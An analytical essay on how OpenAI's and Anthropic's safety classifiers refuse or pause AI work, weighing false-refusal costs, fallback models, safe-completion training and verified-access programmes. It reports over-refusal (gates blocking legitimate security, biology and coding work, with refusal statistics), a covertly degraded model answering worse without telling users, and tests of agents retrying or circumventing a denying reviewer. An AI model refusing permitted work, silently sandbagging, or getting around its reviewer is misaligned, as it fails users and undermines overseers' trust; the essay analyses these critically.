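OpenAI can also restrict access to its API models with strong cyber abilities when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Requests then fail with the error code "cyber_policy". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if a business attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation, so a company that sells a code review tool to 200 customers could lose the service for all of them because of one customer's security test. The restriction lasts seven days unless OpenAI's support staff lift it sooner.

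OpenAI stores no request data for some organisations. For these it also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

A milder restriction is a delay. On a help page about GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that an account with many recent flags may face extra checks on every request to certain models, including requests unrelated to security or biology. OpenAI planned to apply these checks in Codex and ChatGPT, so a week of security testing in one could slow ordinary questions in the other. New flags extend the period of extra checks, and OpenAI gives no fixed length for it.

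Companies have good reason to look at more than one request, but a record of false refusals can mislead them. If a compiler developer's test file triggers the gate ten times, the account shows ten suspicious events, although they all come from one mistake by the gate. People whose legitimate work resembles an attack are the most likely to build up such a record.

Safety gates may also affect people doing routine programming. In the forum post *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a programmer reports getting a warning from OpenAI after using Codex only for ordinary web pages and a tool for editing them. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish what triggered the warning.

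### Who pays for a blocked request

If the gate fires before the model has written anything, Anthropic still charges the customer when the flag concerns biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. A biologist blocked by mistake therefore pays for the refusal. Anthropic doesn't charge when the flag concerns cybersecurity or general harms. It charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and only in the categories where it measured low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. This spares security workers the charge, since they face the least accurate of its classifiers.

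If the gate fires partway through an answer, in any category, the customer pays for both the input and the partial output, which Anthropic tells developers to discard. Suppose a conversation is 200,000 tokens long and the model has written another 4,000 when the gate fires. At Fable 5's launch prices, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* gives as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the blocked call costs $2.20. The discount for text the API has stored from earlier calls would reduce this considerably.

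The refused request also counts towards the limit on how much the customer can send. In the Cursor thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, one user complains that even when rewording works, the extra attempts use up time and credits. The lost time probably matters more to most professionals than the money.

### A six-hour audit

Suppose an agent audits a cryptographic library for six hours and makes 300 calls to a model. All of the work is legitimate, but each call has a 0.1% chance of a false refusal. The chance that all 300 calls get through is 0.999^300, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one interruption is about 26%. If the rate is 0.5% per call, the chance of an interruption rises to about 78%.

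If the gate is equally likely to fire at any point and the session must restart, the average loss is three hours. Saving the session's state every hour reduces the average loss to half an hour.

The second attempt may fail as well. When p is the false refusal rate and the agent needs n calls in a row without a refusal, the expected number of calls is

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

Without saved states, n is 300. With hourly saved states, the agent needs six runs of 50 uninterrupted calls. The table gives the results in hours.

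| False refusals per call | Chance of at least one interruption | Expected time, restarting from the beginning | Expected time, with hourly saved states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 7.0 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 0.5% | 78% | 14.0 hours | 6.8 hours |

At the higher rate, the six-hour job takes an average of 14 hours if every interruption sends the agent back to the start. Saving the state each hour cuts that to 6.8 hours, a slightly bigger improvement than reducing false refusals by four-fifths without saving anything. A company that can't yet improve its classifier can still help these users a lot by preserving their work.

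### Why real flags cluster

The calculation assumes that every call has the same chance of a false refusal, regardless of what happened on earlier calls. In practice, the chance depends heavily on the subject and on what is already in the context.

Flags on Fable 5 were uneven at launch. Anthropic reported that they affected under 5% of sessions on average, but its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports refusals in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic published no separate Fable result for ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled version, because the cyber classifiers block the test's central task.

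*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. When Vals counted refusals as wrong answers instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, Fable 5's score on Vals's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

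Suppose 1,000 agent sessions make 300 calls each, and 0.1% of the calls trigger a false refusal, for a total of 300 refusals. If the refusals are independent, about 259 sessions have at least one. If they come in groups of 30, each within a single session, only ten sessions do. The average rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, ten users can barely work and the rest have no trouble.

The independent model therefore overestimates the risk for someone who builds ordinary websites and probably underestimates it for the cryptographic audit. The library may contain keys, encrypted text and tests that imitate attacks. If one of those files sets off the gate, a restarted agent will read the same file and probably stop at the same place. Saved states also help less, because a state saved after the agent opened the file contains the text that triggered the block, and an agent restarted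 from an earlier state will reach the file again. Even the 14-hour estimate may then be too low, because the agent might never finish the audit with that AI model.

### Fable 5's invisible safeguard

In each of these cases, the user can at least find out that a gate has fired. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it had a safeguard that weakened its answers about developing frontier language models without any sign to the user. The safeguard covered, for example, requests for help with the systems that train these models or with the design of AI chips.

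The original system card, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), listed three methods. Anthropic could alter the prompt before it reached the model. It could add steering vectors, sets of numbers that shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of its weights or a small add-on. The revised card reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, but it doesn't describe how much worse the released version's answers were.

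Anthropic worried about speeding up rival developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers that concerned it most were also the most willing to break those terms. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

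Those small numbers imply a heavy effect on a few customers. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to at least 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, as AI developers may well be.

Anthropic later explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement that Willison reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Users who can see when a safeguard fires can try different requests until one gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

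The backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without its user's knowledge is "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to downgrade these requests openly, as it did in biology and security. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) records other objections. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the "secret sabotage" made it more credible that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research.

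Anthropic apologised the next day and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. It kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company defended the restriction partly on national security grounds, arguing that foreign adversaries could otherwise use Claude to optimise their own AI chips.

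Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, even if some were competitive, and that its serious mistake was hiding what it was doing.

### Why hidden degradation can cost more than a block

According to Robotwave's *AI Waves 13*, the research platform alphaXiv objected to silently weakened answers because, when an experiment fails after one, the researcher can't tell whether the fault lies in the idea, the implementation or the AI provider.

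Suppose a researcher asks for code to test a new training method. If the gate blocks the request openly, the researcher spends an hour moving to another model, at a cost of perhaps $100. If the model silently provides poor code, the researcher may spend $6,000 running it for three days on rented computers, conclude that the method doesn't work, and perhaps abandon a good idea. On these invented figures, an open safeguard could make 60 times as many mistakes before it cost honest users as much money.

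Hidden degradation also casts doubt on answers that the safeguard never touched. Anyone who worked on language models and got a disappointing result from Fable 5 had reason to wonder whether Anthropic had caused it. To rule that out, they would have had to repeat the work on another model.

Secrecy also weakens the claim of very few false positives. Users who are openly blocked can complain, and their complaints can reveal mistakes that the company's own tests missed. Someone who just got a mediocre answer would have had nothing specific to report.

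Anthropic did give something up, because a rival can now see which requests trigger the safeguard and look for wording that avoids it. The classifier may need a wider safety margin as a result. Anthropic warned in June that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. But by September it listed frontier model development among the categories with low volumes of false positives, so any increase seems to have been small or temporary. A low volume can also mean that few people ask about the subject.

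## Refusals that keep the work

A gate can withhold a dangerous answer without destroying the work around it. A non-destructive refusal withholds the risky part but leaves finished work, session state and a way to continue. The term isn't standard, and companies have built parts of the idea under other names, such as "fallback" and "safe completion". Five tests help to compare the designs:

- Finished output survives: the user keeps the text, files and results that the model had completed before the gate fired.
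- Session state survives: the conversation, the plan and the record of what the agent has already done remain usable.
- The user learns what the gate stopped: the notice points to a step or passage, and not just to a subject such as biology.
- The user can continue: there is a next step other than starting again.
- The gate still withholds the risky part: a design that fails here is just a weaker gate.

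### Anthropic's fallback

On Anthropic's API, developers have to switch fallback on. They can let Anthropic choose the second model according to the reason for the refusal, or name up to three models, which the API tries in order. If the gate is triggered before the first model has written anything, the second model gets the original request.

Suppose the gate fires partway through an answer, after Fable 5 has written three paragraphs explaining a bug in a cryptographic library and asked the developer's software to run a test. If the software is streaming the answer (showing it as the model writes), the three paragraphs stay in place. The API inserts a marker that names both models and the category of the refusal, and the second model continues from the end of the third paragraph. It can read those paragraphs, but not Fable's private reasoning or its request to run the test. A search or other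 tool call that ran on Anthropic's servers can stay in the history if its result arrived before the block.

If the software isn't streaming, the API leaves out the three paragraphs, and the second model starts over without seeing them. This is probably because the user hasn't seen the first attempt either, so starting over causes no confusion. With streaming, the text has already reached the user and can't be taken back, and a fresh answer might contradict it.

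Streaming fallback also weakens the safety argument for throwing away partial answers, because Anthropic keeps the interrupted text and has another model build on it.

After a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, because the first model's gate would probably fire again on the same history. This spares the user repeated refusals, but one false refusal can leave an agent on a weaker model for many steps.

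Falling back to a second model does not always work. No second model is recommended for requests that seem intended to extract the model's private reasoning. If the second model is overloaded, the user still gets the refusal. An agent may also call other models through its tools, and each of those calls needs its own fallback settings, so a developer who sets up fallback only for the main agent can still lose the other models' work.

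By default, Claude's apps, including Claude Code, automatically switch to a weaker model when a request is flagged. Anthropic explains on its help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the gate again if the flagged request is still in the conversation. If users turn automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message and retry or send it unchanged to a weaker model. Someone halfway through a difficult proof may well prefer the pause.

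OpenAI tried another kind of switching in September 2025, for emotional conversations in ChatGPT. According to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), ChatGPT temporarily switched models for individual messages and would tell users which model was active if they asked. Switching temporarily limits the loss of quality, but a user who doesn't ask can't tell which model wrote which answer, whereas Anthropic labels each one.

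### OpenAI's pause for a second check

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that, like Anthropic's probe, read the main model's internal numbers as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system blocks the content if it is harmful. Otherwise, the text resumes and the user has lost only some time.

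As with the probe, false alarms at the first stage do little harm. If the first stage pauses 2% of harmless answers and the second check wrongly blocks one in 40 of those, the system blocks only 0.05% of harmless answers and delays another 1.95%.

The design helps users less when an answer fails the second check. In June 2026, the notice for GPT-5.6 was "This content can't be shown". While the check was running, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that didn't use the extra check. OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models without telling the user. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI justified the retry option by saying that its new safeguards could cause friction for honest users. Its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models.

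A later version of the help page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, still mentions the wait but no longer mentions the retry. It advises blocked users to narrow the request and include only the necessary context. GPT-6 Astra still pauses and checks, but it is unclear whether its users are offered a lesser model.

In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a scientist describes leaving Codex to work overnight on a research task in August 2026, with a deadline approaching. Codex stopped with a notice about biological research. The scientist then asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same notice. The post doesn't include the original request, so the first block may have been justified. But in the follow-up, the scientist asked for exactly what a non-destructive refusal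 would provide, and the system had no way to supply it.

OpenAI has a more forgiving design for a different problem, an agent that goes beyond its instructions. A monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is doing something nobody asked for, such as deleting data. If the problem looks serious, the monitor can pause the conversation. In products such as ChatGPT and Codex, the user can then read an explanation, review what the agent did and decide whether to resume, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A task running through the API just stops.

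This kind of pause preserves nearly all the work, but a company can't use it unchanged for suspected misuse. If an agent may be exceeding its instructions, the user can sensibly approve the next step because they are the person at risk. But approval from a user suspected of misuse is no safeguard, so a second classifier or another person has to decide.

The pause also works only if someone has stored the conversation. OpenAI can't automatically pause some API runs, because the requests arrive separately with nothing to connect them. The monitor runs while the agent works and doesn't check actions beforehand, so the agent may do some harm before the pause.

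### Safe completion

A model can also avoid the interruption by answering the safe part of a request itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Earlier models such as o3 learned either to comply or to refuse, depending mainly on what the user seemed to intend, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 answered in full when the researchers asked for the electrical details needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused outright when they asked for the same details in a sentence that began "Tell me how to light".

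GPT-5 withheld the numbers when given the neutrally worded request. It told the user to consult the fireworks standards, the manufacturer's data sheet and a licensed professional. It also offered to write a checklist for suppliers, or a circuit model with symbols that the user could replace with the manufacturer's values.

In the first of two training stages, a reasoning model receives a request together with OpenAI's written safety policy and chooses a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. A second model removes unsafe examples. GPT-5 then learns from the remaining answers and the reasoning behind them, without seeing the policy text.

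In the second stage, GPT-5 practises on requests and receives a reward for each answer. One scoring model rates the answer's helpfulness, *h*, from 0 to 1, and another rates its safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A useful alternative counts as helpful even if it doesn't do what the user asked. The scores below are invented.

| Answer to a dual-use request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
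|---|---|---|---|
| Every operational detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Some operational detail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The general explanation gets the highest reward, as OpenAI intends. But the answer with some operational detail also gets a higher reward than the bare refusal, so the method depends on the model finding a good safe answer. Where no such answer exists, a mild violation could get a higher reward than a refusal.

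OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to fit the new training. The test is now whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the request seeks advice or instructions for wrongdoing. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but not a procedure.

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though the researchers think those extra failures were probably less severe.

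Human reviewers then compared the two versions on prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% of the answers from the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than o3's. Among its unsafe answers to 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grading model rated 14.7% as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

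The helpfulness results are weaker evidence about preserving work. On the automatic grader's scale from 1 to 4, a bare refusal scores 1, and a refusal with some safety education scores 2. A model can therefore score much higher without completing any of the task. The fireworks technician who needed a number would still have to get it elsewhere. The researchers also graded answers to prompts, not long agent sessions in which one missing piece can hold up everything after it.

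OpenAI still trains its models this way. When it tested them on biology prompts without separate classifiers, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 97.0% of dual-use prompts, up from 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 2.2% of benign prompts, up from 1.1%. A separate classifier can block a careful partial answer after the model has written it, so the method preserves work only if the classifiers accept such answers.

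Researchers are also trying to improve refusals without retraining the whole model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a steering method that doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but moves its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This is narrower than safe completion, and it suits a company that is satisfied with what its model refuses and only wants the refusals to be more useful.

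### What developers can add

Developers who build agents on these models can preserve work themselves. Suppose an agent is reviewing 12 functions in a cryptographic library and writing a finding on each. On the seventh, it tries to confirm a timing leak by recovering a key, and the gate blocks the attempt.

If the software saves the agent's state before each function, a refusal on function seven doesn't erase the other findings. The software can restore the state from the start of function seven, leave that function unreviewed and move on to function eight. The saved state should include the code, the six completed findings and a list of what remains. It should also include a log of actions outside the session, such as emails and published packages, so that the agent doesn't repeat them. Git can keep the code, but the developer has to store the conversation and the log separately. Each save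 has to come before the agent opens the file that triggers the refusal.

The developer can also have the software refuse a single tool call and let the agent carry on. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to have the software compare each proposed call with the approved scope of the work before running it. The software should deny unauthorised calls and hold ambiguous or risky ones for a person to approve. If the reviewer is unavailable, the call should not run. This review is separate from OpenAI's own gate, which can still stop the session.

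Refusing one call is safe only if the agent accepts the refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting models just after an automatic reviewer had denied an action. A model could stop or look for a safer alternative, but it failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a badly configured setting to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. The tasks simulated office work, so the result is only indirect evidence about an agent trying to finish a security audit.

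Anthropic's batch service already handles each request separately. If the developer submits the 12 functions as separate requests in one batch and the gate refuses the seventh, the developer still gets results for the other 11 and can send the seventh to another model. Anthropic doesn't offer automatic fallback for batches, so the developer's software has to find the refused items itself. This approach is less useful when the parts depend on each other, for example when function eight can't be understood without the finding on function seven.

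Marking the gap would make the incomplete result safer to use. In place of the seventh finding, the report could include this note: "Suspected timing leak. Key recovery test blocked, category cybersecurity. Not confirmed." If the agent left the finding out, a reader might assume that function seven had no problem. In unfinished code, the gap could be a function that stops the program with a clear error, so that nobody ships it by accident. The developer's software can write this note even when the AI company names only a policy area, because the software tracks which step it was running. Anthropic's marker in a streamed fallback is similar, but it shows where one model took over from another, not which part of the task is missing.

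Removing only the flagged item from the context would preserve the most work, but it requires the AI company's help. Removing the whole turn, as Anthropic advises, may mean losing 20 files to remove one. The company could return a label identifying the file or tool result that contributed most to the score. This is a proposal, and it wouldn't always work. The model may have summarised the file in later messages, and those messages would also have to be removed. Or the file may be essential to the task, as the tests were for Klabnik's compiler.

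Each score in the table describes what a design does when the gate blocks something, except in the row on OpenAI's second check clearing an answer. "Partly" means the design saves only some of the work or gives only a broad reason. Scores for designs that developers add apply only if the AI company's gate lets the session continue.

| Design | Finished output survives | Session state survives | User learns what the gate stopped | User can continue | Risky part withheld | Status |
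|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain API refusal | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | In use |
| Anthropic fallback, streaming | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly, since a weaker model may answer | In use |
| Anthropic fallback, not streaming | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly, since a weaker model may answer | In use |
| Claude apps, pause instead of switching | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, until the user chooses a weaker model | In use |
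| OpenAI second check, answer cleared | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Not needed | In use |
| OpenAI second check, answer blocked | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Yes | In use |
| OpenAI pause for user review | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Partly, since the agent may act first | In use, but not for misuse |
| Safe completion | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Mostly | In use |
| Saved states | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Developers can add |
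| Refusing one tool call | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent accepts it | Developers can add |
| Finished parts with a marked gap | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Depends on the finished parts | Proposal |
| Removing only the flagged item | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Depends on later messages | Proposal |

Several of these designs work well together. Users need a marked gap to see what went wrong, because a saved state doesn't show it. A developer could refuse the key recovery call, mark the gap and keep a saved state in case the AI company's own gate stops the whole session.

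### When the finished part is dangerous

The most serious objection is that partial results may themselves be harmful. Suppose an agent has mapped a hospital's network and listed its unpatched servers, and the user then asks for ransomware. A report that omitted only the ransomware and marked the omission would still give the attacker a list of targets. OpenAI includes this problem in its threat model for Astra, warning that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into a harmful workflow.

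A company can recheck the finished parts in light of the blocked request. It can apply the decision rule for setting thresholds to each part, using the harm that part would add on its own. The network map would fail this check, while the 11 findings on a user's own library would probably pass.

It also matters whether the user already has the material, because a company can withhold only what it hasn't yet delivered. An attacker can record a streamed answer as it arrives, so deleting it from the screen afterwards mostly hurts honest users. The same is true of deleting files that the agent has already written to the user's disk.

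Some work can't be divided into safe and risky parts. If a model finds a new attack on a cipher in use, one sentence containing the main idea may be enough for an expert to reconstruct the rest. Returning the finished half of the proof could reveal the whole attack, so the company would have to withhold all of the work.

### What an explanation gives away

Explaining a refusal can help attackers as well as honest users. OpenAI told outside testers which stage of Astra's safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI reports that this feedback let them probe likely weak points "far more systematically" than ordinary access would have. Four private testing companies had the feedback and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but a less robust gate might have done worse.

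Users still need some explanation when a system refuses. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise published material about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot refused with a vague reference to blocked content and gave a reason only after further questions. El Touny proposes that systems give partial or milder answers where they can and, when they must refuse, show a short reason and offer any available alternative. El Touny illustrates these proposals with mocked-up examples but didn't test whether they help users or attackers.

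A reasonable compromise is to identify the blocked item without explaining the score. A compiler developer who reads "The gate stopped at the memory test in this file" knows what to set aside. The message doesn't reveal the threshold, which classifier fired or how close the request came to passing. An attacker also learns something from it, but could learn much of that anyway by sending the parts separately. For biological weapons, where the potential harm is greatest, a company might reasonably give only the category.

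### The cost of continuing

A weaker model may answer badly, especially if it takes over in the middle of an answer. Suppose Fable has worked out in its private reasoning that a step in a proof needs an extra condition, but hasn't yet written the condition down. The second model receives only the text written so far and may finish the proof without the condition. The user then has a complete but wrong proof, which could be worse for them than an obvious refusal.

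The label on the answer reduces this risk, because the user knows which part to check. Fable 5's invisible safeguard lacks this advantage of visible fallback. Developers can also name a fallback model that they have tested on their own task, or have the software stop when a mistake would have serious consequences. For routine work such as formatting a table, the weaker model is probably good enough.

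Extra checks also slow the work, though usually only a little. In the six-hour audit with 300 calls, suppose each check takes 10 seconds. If 2% of calls trigger one, the checks add one minute to the audit. If an account with many recent flags gets a check on every call, they add 50 minutes. In the same forum thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user doing diabetes research complains that Astra pauses on every turn and still occasionally blocks harmless requests.

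Some users would rather have a request blocked than have another model answer it. A researcher comparing two models can't use answers that a third model wrote. A company may have approved only one model for its medical records or financial calculations, and an automatic switch would break its rules. Anthropic therefore leaves fallback off in the API unless customers ask for it, and lets app users turn it off.

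A plain refusal may also be right when a user states a harmful purpose. Yuan and colleagues describe a policy under which a model should politely decline if a user says "I want to blow up this building", even if the user asks only for general information that the model would give anyone else.

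## Wider access for verified users, and appeals

Saving a session doesn't complete the step that the gate blocked. A user with a legitimate purpose still needs that step allowed, but the request alone may not show that it is legitimate, because a defender and an attacker could write the same words. In February 2026, OpenAI responded to this problem with a trusted access programme, which it called an "identity and trust-based framework". Such programmes relax the gate for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

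Typing a claim of permission into the chat isn't enough to verify a user, because anyone can do it. In Campbell and colleagues' study, such claims were even associated with more refusals.

A real identity check can let a company allow requests it would otherwise block. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 requests to confirm a software flaw by exploiting it comes from an attacker. At the earlier costs of $10 for a false refusal and $100,000 for a harmful answer, the decision rule blocks requests if more than 1 in 10,000 is harmful, so it blocks all of these. Now suppose that 90% of the honest requests come from people who can pass the check, but only 5% of the attackers' requests do. Among requests from people who pass, about 1 in 18,000 is harmful, so the rule allows them. If a harmful answer cost $1 million, the threshold would be about 1 in 100,000 and the company would need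 a stricter check, which is a good reason to have several tiers.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for biological AI, borrows its method from banks, which verify new customers and then watch their transactions for signs of money laundering. Monitoring is needed to detect verified users who gradually turn to misuse, but it can't show who is responsible without an identity check. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) similarly argue that managed access provides a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool.

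### The security programmes

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers. In the announcement, Anthropic concedes that its generally available models "block most cyber work". OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, Blue and Red.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main requirements | Intended work | Target wait |
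|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, plus business registration for organisations; multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced weekly | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing, background checks, stricter sign-in and device controls | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer |
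| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; review with the US government | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | None set |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Identity or organisation check; individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key | Incident response, malware analysis, secure code review, testing patches | None given |
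| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research | None given |

Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, explains what evidence Red Team Access requires. An established testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A company's in-house team needs more, including proof of a security programme and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

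The programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. It doesn't cover Fable, so a verified user has to switch to another model. Users can get access through Claude's paid plans, the API and several cloud services. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, is mostly excluded because it doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags.

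Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a default retention period of 30 days for Mythos models. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls.

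At every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology gates also stay on, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block permitted security work. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) therefore overstates what users get when it describes the arrangement as closer monitoring in exchange for models without their filters.

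OpenAI's Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, so a verified individual normally gets fewer refusals only on older models. These limits may explain why Astra still refused to unscramble veritas's fingerprinting script with Daybreak Blue switched on. The refusal also cited biology, which Daybreak doesn't cover.

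Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. Daybreak works in Codex, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Responses API, and with fewer models on Amazon Bedrock. It isn't available in every region. Daybreak is off by default, so approved users who forget to turn it on can still face the ordinary gate. Joining doesn't change an organisation's data-retention settings, and zero data retention requires separate approval. OpenAI still blocks some requests from approved users, including ones it finds too ambiguous to complete safely.

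### The biology programmes

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic describes as available to "vetted organizations". Anthropic's announcements don't set out tiers or required documents for this programme, as they do for the cyber programme. The 30-day retention rule also applies to life scientists, and Anthropic mentions the temporary exception for customers with zero data retention only for the cyber programme.

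OpenAI's equivalent is narrower still. According to *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The form in *Trusted access for biology research* asks applicants about channels for reporting misconduct and controls against insider threats. Universities have these, but an independent scientist is unlikely to have a formal system for reporting misconduct.

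### One developer's application

Suppose the sole maintainer of an open-source cryptographic library pays for Claude's Max plan. Fable 5.2 finds what looks like a timing leak. The maintainer asks it to confirm the leak by recovering a test key, and the request triggers the safety gate.

The developer can apply to Anthropic as an individual, but only for Defense Access. The application requires a passport or other government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of the work. The developer must also use multi-factor sign-in, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. From 15 December 2026, the multi-factor method must resist phishing, and long-lived API keys will no longer be allowed. The developer can't change or withdraw the application after submitting it.

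If Anthropic approves the application, access turns on automatically, and the developer switches to Mythos 5.2 or Opus 5.5 and tries again. The key recovery test may still fail, because Defense Access covers "vulnerability triage and validation" while exploit development belongs to Red Team Access, the higher tier, and recovering a key could count as either. A maintainer working alone can't apply for Red Team Access. Registering a company wouldn't be enough, since a small testing firm without a recognised credential needs at least two certified testers and a year of registration.

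If Anthropic turns the application down, the developer can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic favours sources it can check independently, so it would make sense to add links to published security fixes in the library. If Anthropic meets its two-day target both times, the second decision arrives about 11 days after the first application.

The developer could also try Daybreak Blue. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key and turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and ordinary email recovery. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the account. A developer who fails the identity check can retry only if the system offers another attempt. OpenAI says its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

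The library might get some help without an application. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects free, regular security scans by its strongest models. A scan could find the leak, but it wouldn't let the developer finish the interrupted test.

### Õunapuu's complaint

In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 19 November 2026), software engineer Herman Õunapuu describes a refusal from the user's side. After news that hackers had raised the freezer temperature in an Estonian supermarket, Õunapuu asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product Õunapuu was working on. It found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix, but when Õunapuu told it to go ahead, the safeguards stopped the work.

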